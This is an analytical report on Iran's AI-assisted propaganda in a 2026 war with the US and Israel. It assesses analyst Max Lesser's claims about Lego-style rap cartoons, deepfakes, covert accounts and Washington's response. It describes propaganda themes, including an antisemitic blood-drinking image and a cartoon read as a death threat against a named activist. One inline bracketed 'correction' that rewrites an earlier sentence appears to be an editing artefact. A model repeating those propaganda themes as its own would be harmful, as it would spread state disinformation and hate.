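# Iran's AI Influence Operations in the 2026 War: Max Lesser's Account and the Evidence

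## The war, Iran's propaganda bodies and the terms used

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the war that followed, Iranian state bodies and friendly outlets used artificial intelligence (AI) to make propaganda, much of it for foreign audiences. The best-known examples are short Lego-style cartoons, set to American-style rap, that mock President Donald Trump. Explosive Media, a Tehran-based outlet, makes many of them. Fabricated battle pictures, social media accounts under false names and hacking accompanied the cartoons. In May 2026 Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, argued that Iran was combining all of these methods and reaching Americans in a way it had not a year earlier. An April opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, had gone further, arguing that Iran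 was already building the disinformation system of the future.

### The war since February

The heaviest fighting lasted from 28 February, when US and Israeli forces began bombing Iran, until a ceasefire on 8 April. On the first day they killed dozens of senior figures, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had ruled for more than three decades. His son Mojtaba, who was wounded in the attack, succeeded him. As Al-Shalchi reported in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (2026), the bombing destroyed Iran's small air force and nearly all of its navy, but Iran still had enough missiles and drones to keep striking back. It fired on Israel, US bases and Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil is shipped, and fuel prices rose worldwide.

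Iran's messaging repeatedly refers to a strike on the first day of the war that hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Officials said it killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Early US investigations found that American forces were probably responsible. Iranian propagandists therefore had a real atrocity to use alongside their fakes.

The ceasefire of 8 April was meant to last two weeks. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports, and on 21 April Trump extended the truce without an end date. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), an agreement on 17 June required Tehran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and in return Washington waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely. Five days later, Pakistani and Qatari mediators announced a framework for reaching a final peace within 60 days, as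 RFE/RL reported in *US, Iran Agree On Roadmap Toward Reaching Final Deal, Mediators Say*.

That peace never came, because the truce broke down on 8 July after clashes at sea. Two days later Trump declared it over but agreed to keep talking, according to The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026). By August the two sides could not agree on whether the 60 days had begun. In *Iran, US not discussing ceasefire extension, senior Iranian official says* (Hafezi, 2026), a senior Iranian source said that Tehran saw no start date for the deal, so there was nothing to extend. In late August, *After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame* (Nakhoul, 2026) described a costly stalemate, with Iran's government under economic siege but still in power.

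The stalemate continues in early December 2026, and the United States is again blockading Iranian ports. Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026), a digest of CBS News updates, reports that on 1 December Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement and Iranian officials said they had "clear, specific" plans to break the blockade. On 4 December Trump said the United States was "waiting" on Iran and could act again quickly. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump* reports that Pakistan had renewed its offer to host talks hours earlier and that Trump did not say whether he would accept.

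The war is still going on, and the two accounts of Iran's propaganda date from roughly its first ten weeks. They cover the bombing and the first truce, but not what Iran has done since July.

### Who does what in Tehran

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), or Revolutionary Guards, is a military force that Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini founded in 1979 to protect the new Islamic Republic. It is separate from the regular army and answers to the supreme leader. It controls the country's ballistic missiles and also works in propaganda and hacking. In March 2026, researchers at Clemson University linked about sixty accounts with invented identities to the IRGC, according to the PolitiFact fact-checker Tuquero (2026).

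The Basij is the IRGC's volunteer militia, with branches in neighbourhoods, universities and workplaces. The authorities have sent its members against protesters, and some members also argue the government's case online. Their posts are hard to trace to the state because an outside observer cannot tell whether a volunteer is following an instruction or simply believes what he writes.

The Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) is Iran's civilian intelligence agency. Its minister sits in the president's cabinet, though no one gets the post against the supreme leader's wishes. MOIS has its own hackers, who work under a different chain of command from the IRGC's, so "Iranian hackers" can refer to either group. The US Treasury sanctioned the ministry in 2022 over cyberattacks on the Albanian government.

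Islamic Republic of Iran Broadcasting (IRIB) has a legal monopoly on radio and television in Iran, and the supreme leader appoints its head. IRIB also broadcasts abroad, in English through Press TV and in Arabic through Al-Alam. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Clemson group, told Tuquero that most state media output is pro-Iranian and hostile to America, Israel and Saudi Arabia, with occasional false items.

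Besides these four, Iran's embassies also spread propaganda. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Use of Information Warfare* (2026), a briefing from a New York security research group, singles out the embassies in South Africa and Zimbabwe for the jokes about Trump that they post on X. Embassies post under their own names, so the source is clear. The briefing describes Explosive Media's relationship with the Iranian government as unclear, although it notes that the government has promoted its videos.

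The Iranian state began building its online influence operation after the protests of 2009, which foreign commentators nicknamed the "Twitter Revolution". By 2011 it had recruited thousands of people trained in blogging, content production and design, and had begun to open Facebook and Twitter accounts that hid their official origin. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Tuquero that the material these networks push is "biased and covertly placed, but it is rarely wholly invented". American officials, however, have mostly talked about the invented material.

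### The internet shutdown

Iran's government cut most of its citizens off from the global internet when the war began. By 6 May the shutdown had reached its 68th day, according to Behnam Ben Taleblu, the head of FDD's Iran programme, who spoke alongside Lesser at the public event FDD's *AI on the Front Line* (2026). That count puts the start on 28 February, the day of the first strikes. The government made exceptions, and on 10 March a spokesperson said that connections would go to "those who can carry our voice further". Iran had also shut down the internet during earlier protests, again leaving access to people whose messages it liked.

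Taleblu argued from this that if the government's supporters at home cannot load the videos, the videos must be for somebody else. His argument is a reason not to dismiss them as talk for domestic supporters, as analysts in Washington often do with the boasts of authoritarian governments. It seems right to me for an English-language rap posted to Instagram or X, because Iran blocks both services even in peacetime and the lyrics rely on American politics and slang.

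[Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip. It should read: "For an English-language rap posted to Instagram or X, the inference is sound: Iran blocks both services even in peacetime, and the lyrics lean on American politics and slang."]

The inference holds for English posts on foreign platforms but is weaker for other material. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that Iran was making fake images "to lie to their own people". The shutdown does not rule this out, since IRIB can show a fabricated picture on television to viewers with no internet. At the FDD event, Lesser said that Explosive Media also makes videos in Persian, with Shia religious imagery and much more violence, and he took these to be for Iranians. These videos may not be meant only for people inside Iran, however, because Iran also targets Iranians who live abroad.

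### Terms

An influence operation is an organised effort, open or hidden, to change what a chosen audience believes or does. Before the 2024 US election, for instance, Iran ran a website called Savannah Times that posed as a local paper in Georgia. Tuquero's narrower definition requires inauthentic accounts and inaccurate information, so it would exclude an embassy joking under its own name, although the embassy targets the same audience.

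Disinformation is false material that someone spreads with intent to deceive. The state-controlled Tehran Times did this when it shared an AI-generated image that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar wrecked by an Iranian strike. Intent is hard to establish. Many accounts that spread falsehoods have no known link to Tehran, and Lesser told Tuquero that he had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, some apparently for advertising money.

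A narrative is a story that gives events a meaning and assigns blame. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation Witness says Iran's narrative presents the country as "oppressed yet militarily victorious". People can still believe the story of the brave victim after a fact-checker shows that the radar picture is false, because the story never depended on the picture. Lesser considers promoting a narrative the more potent use of AI. At the FDD event he said that the deepfake "apocalypse" journalists had warned about for years had not happened, and that false claims are easier to debunk than narratives are to combat.

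A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI and presented as a record of something real. Iran's embassy in Austria posted one, a picture of a child's bloodied backpack, as if it came from the Minab school. The Lego cartoons are also AI-made, but they are not deepfakes because viewers don't take them for footage.

In a hack-and-leak operation, someone steals private material and publishes it to damage or influence a person or group. IRGC hackers tried this in 2024, when they broke into Trump's election campaign and offered the stolen material to journalists.

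A psychological operation uses messages or acts to frighten, demoralise or divide a target group. In December 2023 an X account named @idfleaks told Israeli soldiers: "You and your children … are our legitimate targets around the world". Such a threat can affect the people who receive it even if it is untrue and outsiders don't find it credible. One item can fit several of these terms. The Soufan Center points out that a fake video of a strike on Israel deceives and is also meant to distress Israeli civilians.

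Lesser and the Soufan Center both prefer a broader label, information warfare, which covers propaganda, fakes and hacking. Lesser likes it because he regards the activity as a form of conflict, not merely competition. The drawback is that evidence about one part, such as the popularity of a cartoon, can seem to support claims about another, such as the success of a hack.

### Lesser and the FDD

Lesser studies covert foreign influence as a senior analyst in FDD's cyber and technology centre, where his field is emerging threats. He previously led US policy analysis at Darktrace Federal, a cybersecurity company, and supported the DISARM foundation, which, according to The Cipher Brief, helps people identify disinformation tactics and techniques. He had followed Iranian operations for years before the war, and he watches many of the videos himself.

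Lesser's employer, FDD, founded in 2001, has pressed for a hard line on Tehran for most of its existence, though it calls itself nonpartisan and independent. It campaigned against the 2015 nuclear agreement and supported the "maximum pressure" sanctions of Trump's first term. In 2019, Iran's foreign ministry put FDD and its chief executive on a sanctions list of its own. FDD therefore has some reason to present Iran as a formidable adversary. The US government funds RFE/RL, which interviewed Lesser in May, and The Cipher Brief has published opinion articles by him, so the sources of the two accounts are connected.

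This is a reason to check Lesser's claims rather than dismiss them. Some of what he says runs against any interest in raising alarm. For example, he volunteered that none of Iran's fake American news sites of 2024 went viral. Such remarks deserve more trust than his judgement that the Lego videos were "resonating", which he based on anecdote and the engagement he could see.

Different claims require different evidence. Forensic examination can show that an AI generator made a picture, but investigators need account records, payment records, an admission or intelligence to establish who ordered it. Platform counts measure reach, which large output does not guarantee. Alimardani and a colleague studied more than 9.3 million tweets from Iranian operations and found that over 86% of the Arabic ones had drawn no interaction. To show an effect on opinion, researchers have to compare people who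 saw the material with similar people who did not. American opposition to the war does not by itself show such an effect, because the same Americans were also paying more for fuel.

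## Max Lesser's account of Iran's AI influence operations

### The interview

RFE/RL published its interview with Lesser, *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes*, on 13 May 2026, a week after he had made much the same case on the FDD panel. When asked whether this was the world's first real AI war, Lesser said he wouldn't call it that. Iranian state media had already shown deepfakes during the twelve-day war, mostly, he thought, to convince Iranians that their forces were succeeding. Before that, he had tracked the Iran-backed Houthi movement in Yemen sharing AI-generated pictures of burning ships in the Red Sea. Iran had also tried using AI to influence foreign audiences for years, with little success. By 2026, in his view, its propagandists had learned how to talk to Americans, and for the first time he saw their use of AI "make such a splash".

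He was referring mainly to the Lego cartoons, which he called "probably one of the most successful propaganda efforts" he had seen Iran direct at foreigners. On the panel, he gave them an A+ and attributed part of the improvement to better AI models. In 2020, before ChatGPT, China released a Lego-style film in which a Statue of Liberty figure and a Chinese figure argued about COVID. Lesser remembers its quality as very low. He also repeated others' view that the Iranian authorities now trust and commission members of Generation Z, who know internet culture well.

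The makers try to appeal to Americans who already dislike the war or the president. Lesser described a recent cartoon in which an Iranian man chats with an anti-Trump liberal in Portland, Oregon, with references to Black Lives Matter marches. He was surprised that rainbow imagery has also appeared, given how harshly Iran treats gay people. He summed up the pitch as "You're anti-Trump? We're anti-Trump too." On the panel, he compared the approach with Soviet efforts to co-opt the American anti-nuclear movement during the Cold War.

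Another theme is the "Epstein class", the propagandists' name for American and Israeli elites. The name refers to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted child sex offender who knew many powerful people. Unlike the rainbow imagery, this theme can appeal to Trump voters, many of whom spent 2025 demanding that his administration release its Epstein files. Lesser thinks much of this material also works in Europe, where Iran has run covert accounts promoting Scottish independence and set up fake French news outlets.

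Lesser named several organisations that run the campaigns: the Basij, units of the Revolutionary Guards, the intelligence ministry and IRIB, whose domestic propaganda later spreads abroad. He also described a "gray zone" of civilians who support the government and work independently or nearly so. He placed the makers of the Lego cartoons in this group. They first denied any tie to the government, then admitted that it was a customer, and he could not tell whether they take orders from it. RRM Canada (2026), a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign interference, however, linked the cartoons directly to the Iranian state. Volunteers organise on Telegram, which has few restrictions. On Facebook and Instagram, where Meta enforces its rules more strictly, Iranian operatives have posed as Americans, according to a Meta report that Lesser cited.

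Lesser has seen no "concrete evidence" that Russia, China and Iran are "messaging each other behind the scenes," but he does see them reuse one another's content and copy one another's methods. For instance, Russian hackers stole and leaked material from Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, and Iranian hackers tried to do the same to Donald Trump's in 2024.

### What his claims rest on

Lesser's statement that FDD has documented "hundreds" of Basij accounts comes from *Iranian Influence Operation Floods X With Anti-Protest Messaging* (2026), which he wrote with Maria Riofrio. They found at least 289 accounts on X that posted identical Persian text within a minute of one another, mostly in replies to other people's posts. Most of the accounts shared graphics with Basij logos, and activity fell sharply when Iran cut off the internet on 8 January. The network's roughly 30,000 posts drew about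 18 million views, or around 600 each. Lesser's estimate that there are "probably thousands" of such accounts is an extrapolation. The documented accounts were telling Iranians to stay away from protests, so they are poor evidence of Iran's ability to influence American opinion.

Lesser's claim about recruiting volunteers on Telegram also comes from his own research. FDD (2025) traced a group of X accounts posing as Israelis to a Telegram channel called Car Online, which had roughly 400,000 subscribers. Its organisers told followers what to post and used ChatGPT to translate Persian into Hebrew. They did this in public, and the lack of secrecy made Lesser suspect that someone outside the state was in charge.

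His idea of a gray zone grew out of cases like Iran Hayom, a propaganda outlet that imitated the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom. Its website shared a server with an Iranian video service, and FDD (2025) found that the man who registered the service had once worked for IRIB's Spanish-language channel. Server records can identify a likely participant but not who instructed him, and Lesser could not establish whether the man had acted alone or with the government. Lesser is sometimes less exact when speaking, so his written claims are safer to rely on where the two differ. On the panel, he said that the creator of a website offering a bounty for Trump's death was an IRIB employee, but FDD (2025) had claimed only that the man appeared to have worked there once.

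Lesser's caution about Russia and China also rests on an investigation. In FDD's *Pro-Iranian X Accounts Posing as Chinese, Russian, and North Korean* (2026), he and Kellie McSween examined eight accounts that threatened the United States and Israel on behalf of Iran's partners. X's location labels placed six of the eight in West Asia. The accounts had reposted one another 286 times by 11 March, and all but one had begun posting after the war started. Lesser and McSween could not identify the operators, but some of the apparent Chinese, Russian and North Korean support for Iran online probably came from a few people in the Middle East.

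Three days later his colleague Leah Siskind, with Marina Chernin, made a stronger claim in FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026). They described an "axis" whose members share technology and amplify each other's propaganda, though they added that it needs no close coordination or central command. Lesser's wording is better supported, but it leaves open whether the governments coordinate, because a researcher working from public posts would not normally see their private messages.

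Lesser's other claims, including those about the hack of Trump's campaign and Meta's disclosure, come from published reports and are as reliable as those reports. He should have been more suspicious of one of them, which he repeated to both audiences, that sympathetic Americans send the Lego makers ideas for their next video. That claim comes from the makers, who gain from appearing to have American fans.

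The claim that made the interview newsworthy, that the cartoons succeeded with Americans, rested only on anecdote and visible engagement. When a Defense Department employee in the panel's audience asked how much of the amplification was genuine, Lesser said he couldn't measure it. X now charges a great deal for access to its data, and Meta has shut down CrowdTangle, the tool researchers used to follow posts on its platforms. If he had the data, he would look for new accounts with far more engagement than their age would explain. He added that he would not be surprised if Iran were inflating the figures. Lesser has watched a great deal of Iranian propaganda, but without the platforms' data his A+ is best read as a grade for the cartoons' craft.

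### Why stories may matter more than fakes

Lesser's central argument starts with the fact that a fabricated strike video can be checked, because it shows a specific event, such as a certain building burning on a certain day. Someone can find the original footage, check satellite pictures to see whether the building is still standing, or add a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate. Lesser thinks that years of warnings about deepfakes have also made people warier of them.

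Lesser then argued that a story doesn't depend on any one fact. His example was a cartoon that showed Iran capturing an American airman whom US forces had actually rescued. He recalled that people challenged the makers about this, but it made no difference because the audience was following a story about a victim standing up to an oppressor. He cited Ajit Maan's book *Narrative Warfare* for the view that facts play only a supporting part in what people believe. People whose identity is tied to a story will keep believing it after some of the evidence for it is discredited.

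AI helps with the last step, because a story has to sound as though it comes from the audience's own culture. Iran used to be bad at this. In 2024, the people running its fake American news sites sometimes left their chatbot instructions in published articles. Newer models can supply the slang, music and animation, so a small team in Tehran can tell its story in a form Americans enjoy. For these reasons, Lesser ranks storytelling above deepfakes.

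Jessica Brandt reached a similar view. She used to direct the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the US intelligence office that tracked foreign propaganda, and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). In *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back*, published in June 2026, she pointed out that "you can't fact-check a joke". Viewers can already see that a cartoon is AI-made, so a label saying so adds no information.

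This explains why corrections fail, but it doesn't establish that the stories persuade anyone, since a film can be impossible to refute without changing its viewers' minds. Lesser cited no experiment that compared a story with a fake.

*Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, comes closer to a test. The researchers collected 9,012 posts from the first month of the war from the feeds of 19 accounts on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. The accounts behaved like known Iranian ones, but the researchers did not claim that Iran ran them. They chose Bluesky because its data are free, so the restrictions Lesser complained of shaped this study too. Posts that played on divisions in America and among its allies drew about 41% more reposts than the rest, and posts that blamed Israel for the war drew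 about 20% more. Posts about Iran's strength and suffering drew about 35% fewer.

The comparison shows that grievance spread better than boasting, but it can't show whether stories spread better than fakes, because both groups contained both. The group that did worst included the faked victories, which fits Lesser's account, but it also included real Iranian successes and praise for Khamenei. The group that did best also contained fabrications, including a claim that Trump's son Barron had bought oil futures just before the war. Bluesky's users also lean left, which favors any attack on Trump.

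The fakes and the story are also hard to separate in practice. In CSIS's *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*, Benjamin Jensen and two colleagues argue that faked Iranian victories can work even if people don't fully believe them. In their account, the fakes make American dominance look disputed, which prepares people for the more effective message that corrupt leaders are wasting lives and money.

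A fake also doesn't have to last long to reach many people. In Lesser's own March investigation, an account posing as North Korean attributed an anti-American quotation to Kim Jong Un, which had 1.5 million views by the time he and McSween recorded it that day. A quotation can be checked, but the correction may never reach the people who have already read it. Lesser is right that a story is harder to correct than a fake, but his argument doesn't establish whether it is also more powerful.

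### Washington's response

Lesser told RFE/RL that there "really wasn't a meaningful response from the United States" to the Lego videos. On the panel, he could recall only that somebody might have mentioned them at a press briefing. He had been more hopeful five weeks before the interview. In FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), he and McSween welcomed a leaked cable from Secretary of State Marco Rubio as "a meaningful reassurance" that Washington would do more.

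Rubio had told embassies to counter hostile narratives, expose covert operations and support pro-American voices abroad. He also told diplomats to use X and its Community Notes and to work with the Pentagon's psychological operations units, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*. This is compatible with Lesser's complaint, because Rubio's cable concerns audiences abroad and US law bars the State Department from spending money to influence public opinion at home. Lesser's complaint is fair for the cartoons and their American viewers, but he should not have left the impression that the government had done nothing about foreign propaganda.

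US diplomats thought the effort abroad was too slow. Aaj News' *Iran war damaging US reputation and partnerships globally* describes cables, obtained by Politico, about the war's effects in Bahrain, Azerbaijan and Indonesia. Embassy staff complained that they could mostly share only messages that headquarters had approved. Iranian embassies posted more freely. When Trump threatened to destroy Iranian civilisation, one replied on X that 8 p.m. was "not so good" and asked him to change the time.

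The government had also closed or cut the offices responsible for this work. Congress defunded the State Department's Global Engagement Center shortly before Trump returned to office, after conservatives accused it of censoring their speech. The Turkish news site Harici reports that the FBI then disbanded its foreign influence task force and the State Department shut the centre's successor. Siskind and Chernin also cite cuts to the intelligence office that Brandt once ran, and they want all three rebuilt. In *Legos at War*, the retired army intelligence officer Lawrence Cline (2026) dates the State Department closure to April 2025 and thinks it almost certainly made a unified response harder.

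These offices probably wouldn't have stopped the cartoons. Brandt argues that Washington designed its tools, such as sanctions, exposure and cyber operations, for covert campaigns. They are still useful against fake accounts, so the closures probably did harm there. But they are little use against an embassy that jokes under its own name, or against cartoons of a plastic Trump with his trousers on fire. Replying to the cartoons also risks making the United States look rattled by them.

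The White House also made war videos. On 4 March its X account posted a one-minute clip that opened with footage from the game *Call of Duty* and cut to real missile strikes on Iran. IBTimes UK's *White House Uses Call of Duty 'Killstreak' Footage to Promote Iran Strikes* (2026) reported more than 48 million views. Stoddart (2026), in *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage*, described other clips that mixed in film scenes and put the word "wasted" over explosions. According to Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026), experts told Reuters that the campaign was aimed mainly at young men, and critics said it demeaned the victims of war. The White House was still posting clips when the strikes resumed in July. In Axios's *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* (2026), a spokesperson said that Trump would "never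 apologize for honoring the incredible talent of our warfighters".

These clips promoted the war and did not answer Iran's propaganda, so they don't contradict Lesser's complaint. But they complicate his diagnosis, because he thinks America should learn to speak "the language of the internet", and the White House was doing so to a very large audience. Four days after the strike on the Minab school, it was presenting air strikes as a video game, which helped Iran portray America as a careless bully.

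### Lesser's proposals

Lesser rules out removing the videos because of free speech and because they would reappear elsewhere. Events support the second reason. YouTube blocked Explosive Media's channel on 12 April under its rules on spam and deception, and a month later Cline could still find the videos on X and several other sites. Cline suspects that the US government quietly encouraged YouTube, but offers no evidence.

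Lesser's first priority is to teach the American public how Iran's government treats its own people, how long it has supported terrorism and how it uses propaganda. Brandt would also publicise the repression, mainly to weaken the government at home and its appeal abroad. This only partly counters Iran's messaging to Americans, because much of it is meant only to persuade them that the war is a mistake, and they can believe that even if they know all about Iran's prisons. The CSIS researchers interpret the divisive posts on Bluesky as attempts to make the war seem costly and dishonest rather than to show that Iran was right. AGSI's *Iran's Election Interference Campaigns Against Israel and the United States*, from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, similarly concludes that Iran sought to erode trust more than to secure any particular result.

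Facts about repression therefore rebut the posts that praise Iran, which spread the least. These facts would matter more if Lesser is right that viewers drawn in by anti-Trump jokes begin "feeling emotionally aligned" with Tehran, but he gave no evidence of this. Telling people that the Iranian government is a customer of the cartoonists seems more useful, because it is true, takes one sentence, and doesn't require anyone to change their mind about the war.

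His second proposal is a coordinating body. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the State Department each do some of this work, and he wants one person to lead a common strategy, perhaps the director of "Cognitive Advantage" at the National Security Council. Jensen and his colleagues would go further, with permanent task forces in every military command, stronger embassy digital teams and a restored Voice of America. They also want the government to release verified images and explain the purpose of a war within the first 24 hours of fighting. That assumes the government has settled on a purpose, but Reuters reported that this administration kept changing its reasons for the war.

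Coordination also means deciding whose aims come first. A commentary in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, warned that the Pentagon's goals differ greatly from the State Department's. Reuters found that during Trump's first term, military teams used fake accounts to spread doubt about China's COVID vaccine despite objections from State Department officials. A single coordinator might have stopped that operation, but might also have overruled the diplomats sooner.

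Lesser's third idea is to recruit creative people. He went to an arts high school, and he believes that artists who complain about the government would help if someone told them national security depended on it, much as hackers from the fringes now work in cyber defence. To show the power of propaganda, he cited Khomeini, who spread his ideas in Iran before the revolution through tape recordings made abroad. The comparison is awkward for his case, since Khomeini was an exile attacking a ruler. Brandt notes that Iran's format favours underdogs, and the United States can't plausibly play one. Even if talented animators made a better film than the *Call of Duty* clip, the United States would still be the side dropping the bombs.

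The most basic objection is that a government counter-campaign is propaganda too. That description is fair, since an influence operation can be open and truthful. Rubio's cable counts messages that seek to "shift blame to the United States" as foreign propaganda, according to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site. The danger is that, by this standard, a diplomat might have to rebut an accurate account of the strike on the Minab school.

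Embassies were also told to recruit local influencers, which the Guardian, quoted by Lawfare, described as making American-funded messages feel locally organic. Lesser objects to a similar tactic when Iran uses it. In *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, Klonick (2026) raised the further problem that the government had named one private platform as an instrument of both diplomacy and military psychological operations. Elon Musk, who owns X, is a close Trump ally, so foreign users have reason to wonder whether X's corrections are neutral.

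Lesser has recognized part of this danger. In April he and McSween warned that messages people abroad find manipulative could cause "blowback", and he told RFE/RL that America's story should be "more truthful" than Iran's. Brandt goes further and would rule out covert American campaigns everywhere, because the United States is bad at them and exposure would do more harm than the campaigns do good. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) uncovered more than 50 fake X profiles used in an AI-assisted campaign against Iran's government, and judged that an Israeli agency or a contractor was most likely behind them. Such discoveries make it easier for Tehran to dismiss real Iranian critics as foreign inventions.

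Brandt instead proposes funding broadcasters that criticise the United States as well as Iran. An American outlet that reported both Iran's killing of protesters and what happened at the school in Minab would give up some control over the message, but listeners who already know about the school would have more reason to believe its other reporting.

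## Who makes the Lego and hip-hop videos

Lesser could not tell whether the makers of the best-known Lego cartoons take orders from the Iranian government. The makers have given varying answers, and RRM Canada has tried to answer the question from public posts. The makers' statements and RRM Canada's research concern only one outlet, Explosive Media, although other people make videos that look almost identical.

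### A small team in Tehran

The outlet first called itself Akhbar Enfejari, Persian for "Explosive News", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. In 2025 it posted mostly political commentary by a young Iranian. As tension between Iran and the United States rose in February 2026, its videos became more polished and began to imitate the look of *The Lego Movie*, Combs reported in *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube* (2026).

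A spokesman who calls himself Mr Explosive told the BBC in April that the group had fewer than ten members and had chosen Lego "because it is a world language", The Jerusalem Post reported. In *Legos at War*, Cline quotes a spokesperson who said that the team, working full time, could finish a two-minute video in about 24 hours.

These figures are plausible, though they come from the makers, who may want to look like a handful of talented amateurs. The group seems to have posted a cartoon about the Republican senator Lindsey Graham's death on the day he died in July. Its total output is less clear. The Jerusalem Post reported that new videos were appearing almost daily in April, while Cline counted only about ten in the Lego style by mid-May. The daily posts may have included teasers, short clips and Persian material that Cline left out.

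The AI tools are still unidentified. 404 Media (2026), an American technology news site, did not know in March which ones the makers used. *Iran’s Plastic Propaganda Coup*, from the NUS Middle East Institute, a research centre in Singapore, describes them as simple off-the-shelf models and consumer apps, but it names no product, and its description also covers the memes that Iranian embassies post. The description fits a team of this size, because ten people could not animate two minutes of film by hand in a day.

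The rap soundtracks have their own audience, and the group has put its songs on Spotify and SoundCloud. Word In Black (2026), an American news site for Black readers, quoted a Threads user who had been losing faith in hip-hop until these songs came out. The makers say they get ideas from American fans, a claim Lesser repeated. If true, it would help explain how they know American slang and scandals.

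### What happens in the videos

After the truce of 8 April, Explosive Media posted a video on X with the caption "TACO will always remain TACO". TACO stands for "Trump always chickens out", a joke that a Financial Times columnist coined in 2025 about Trump's retreats on tariffs. AFP's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026) describes several scenes, including one in which a toy Trump huddles with Arab leaders and throws a chair at American military figures. Iranian generals then press a red button labelled "Back to the Stone Age", and destruction spreads across the Middle East.

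Combs described what seems to be the same video. In his account, the destruction is Trump's nightmare about what would follow if he bombed Iran's civilian infrastructure. People suffer in the United States as well as the Middle East, and at the end Trump tearfully eats a taco.

The button carries a phrase that Americans associate with their own air force, because General Curtis LeMay made it famous as a threat against North Vietnam. The taco presents the ceasefire as proof that Trump was frightened. The ceasefire was real, and the claim about Trump's motives is presented as a dream, so there is little to fact-check.

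Other videos repeat a few themes. In one, an Iranian commander raps "You thought you ran the globe, sitting on your throne" while Trump falls into a bullseye made of Epstein files, as McNeil reported in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (2026). Another shows Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, walking Trump like a dog. Prager quotes a chorus in *Iran Blasts YouTube Ban on Lego Mockery Videos*: "Your government is run by pedophiles. They ordered you to die for Israel." The makers portray ordinary Americans more kindly, as people who protest the war or fear having to fight in it.

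The videos also showed Netanyahu drinking blood. Mr Explosive told the BBC that the image represents Netanyahu's "atrocities" and that the videos are anti-Zionist, not antisemitic. His defence is weak, because the accusation that Jews consume blood is a medieval libel that has led to massacres, and one can attack Israeli policy without it.

The state-run Iranian institute Revayat-e Fath made a Lego film in the first days of the war, according to AFP's *Iran deploys Lego-style animation in propaganda war with US, Israel* (2026). People easily confuse the two-minute film, which aired on state television, with Explosive Media's work. It opens with Trump, Netanyahu and the devil looking at an Epstein album. Trump, enraged, presses a red button, and a missile flies towards a classroom of girls in pink headscarves. The screen goes dark, then shows a pink backpack and shoes in the rubble. An Iranian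 officer weeps over the backpack before the Revolutionary Guards take revenge. The film has no dialogue and ends with a dedication to the "martyred" pupils.

That film is solemn, while Explosive Media's English videos are mocking, but both use the toys, the Epstein files and the red button. Narges Bajoghli, who studies Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, told the Wall Street Journal that the Revolutionary Guards began investing in production companies about ten years ago because their older, religious style did not appeal to foreigners. Senior figures resisted the change until the war killed many of them.

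Explosive Media still uses some of the older style in the more religious and violent Persian videos that Lesser mentioned. RRM Canada describes only the format of these videos, a mix of Lego animation and human presenters on Telegram. In one post it reproduces, a presenter says that the Strait of Hormuz is still closed and mocks Trump's 48-hour deadline for opening it.

The difference in violence was smaller by the summer. English videos had already shown missiles hitting the White House, and the July cartoon about Graham has no joke to soften it. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* describes how a cloaked figure frightens Graham at home and he dies of a heart attack. An ambulance takes him away, and a medic ticks "Lindsey" off a list where the next name is "Laura". Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist close to Trump, took this as a death threat,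 which is a reasonable reading given the caption "Who's next?"

### The makers' own account

A representative of the group told The New Yorker that it was a "student-led media team with a background in social activism". He called it "totally independent" and denied that the government, the military or state television had any role. He would not give his name because he feared the videos' success might make the team a target for the US government.

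The group told the Associated Press (AP) that its members make and upload the videos inside Iran. This weakens its claim to be independent, because the government had cut off almost everyone else's internet access. Alimardani of Witness told McNeil that anyone with enough bandwidth to upload them was "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". The group replied on X that journalists kept repeating a false claim, though it had told them repeatedly it was independent.

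Alimardani's argument establishes that the government at least tolerated the group, since the government chose who could use the global internet. But it also gave access to other supporters, and a group with permission to upload videos could still have written them alone.

In April, Mr Explosive sat in silhouette for an interview with the BBC. Under questioning, he admitted that the Iranian government was a "customer", which, according to the BBC, he had never confirmed publicly before. He also said it was "honorable to work for the homeland" and called the previous winter's protests a "Trump-funded coup".

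He still claimed editorial independence, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Both statements can be true, since a production company can sell films to a government and still decide what goes in them. "Customer" could mean that officials order videos in advance, or only that they pay to use finished ones. Either way, the group takes government money, which is hard to reconcile with what its representative had told The New Yorker.

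Editorial independence also means little if the customer can cut off the supplier's internet connection, and the group has shown no sign of testing its independence. In July it answered questions from Sissy Fragho, a Greek activist who had travelled to Iran for Khamenei's funeral. The journalist Θωμά published the exchange in *Iran's Lego team* (2026). When Fragho asked what they disliked about their government, the makers said they don't discuss internal criticisms with foreign audiences. They attributed their success first to God's grace and then to the legacy of their "martyred leader".

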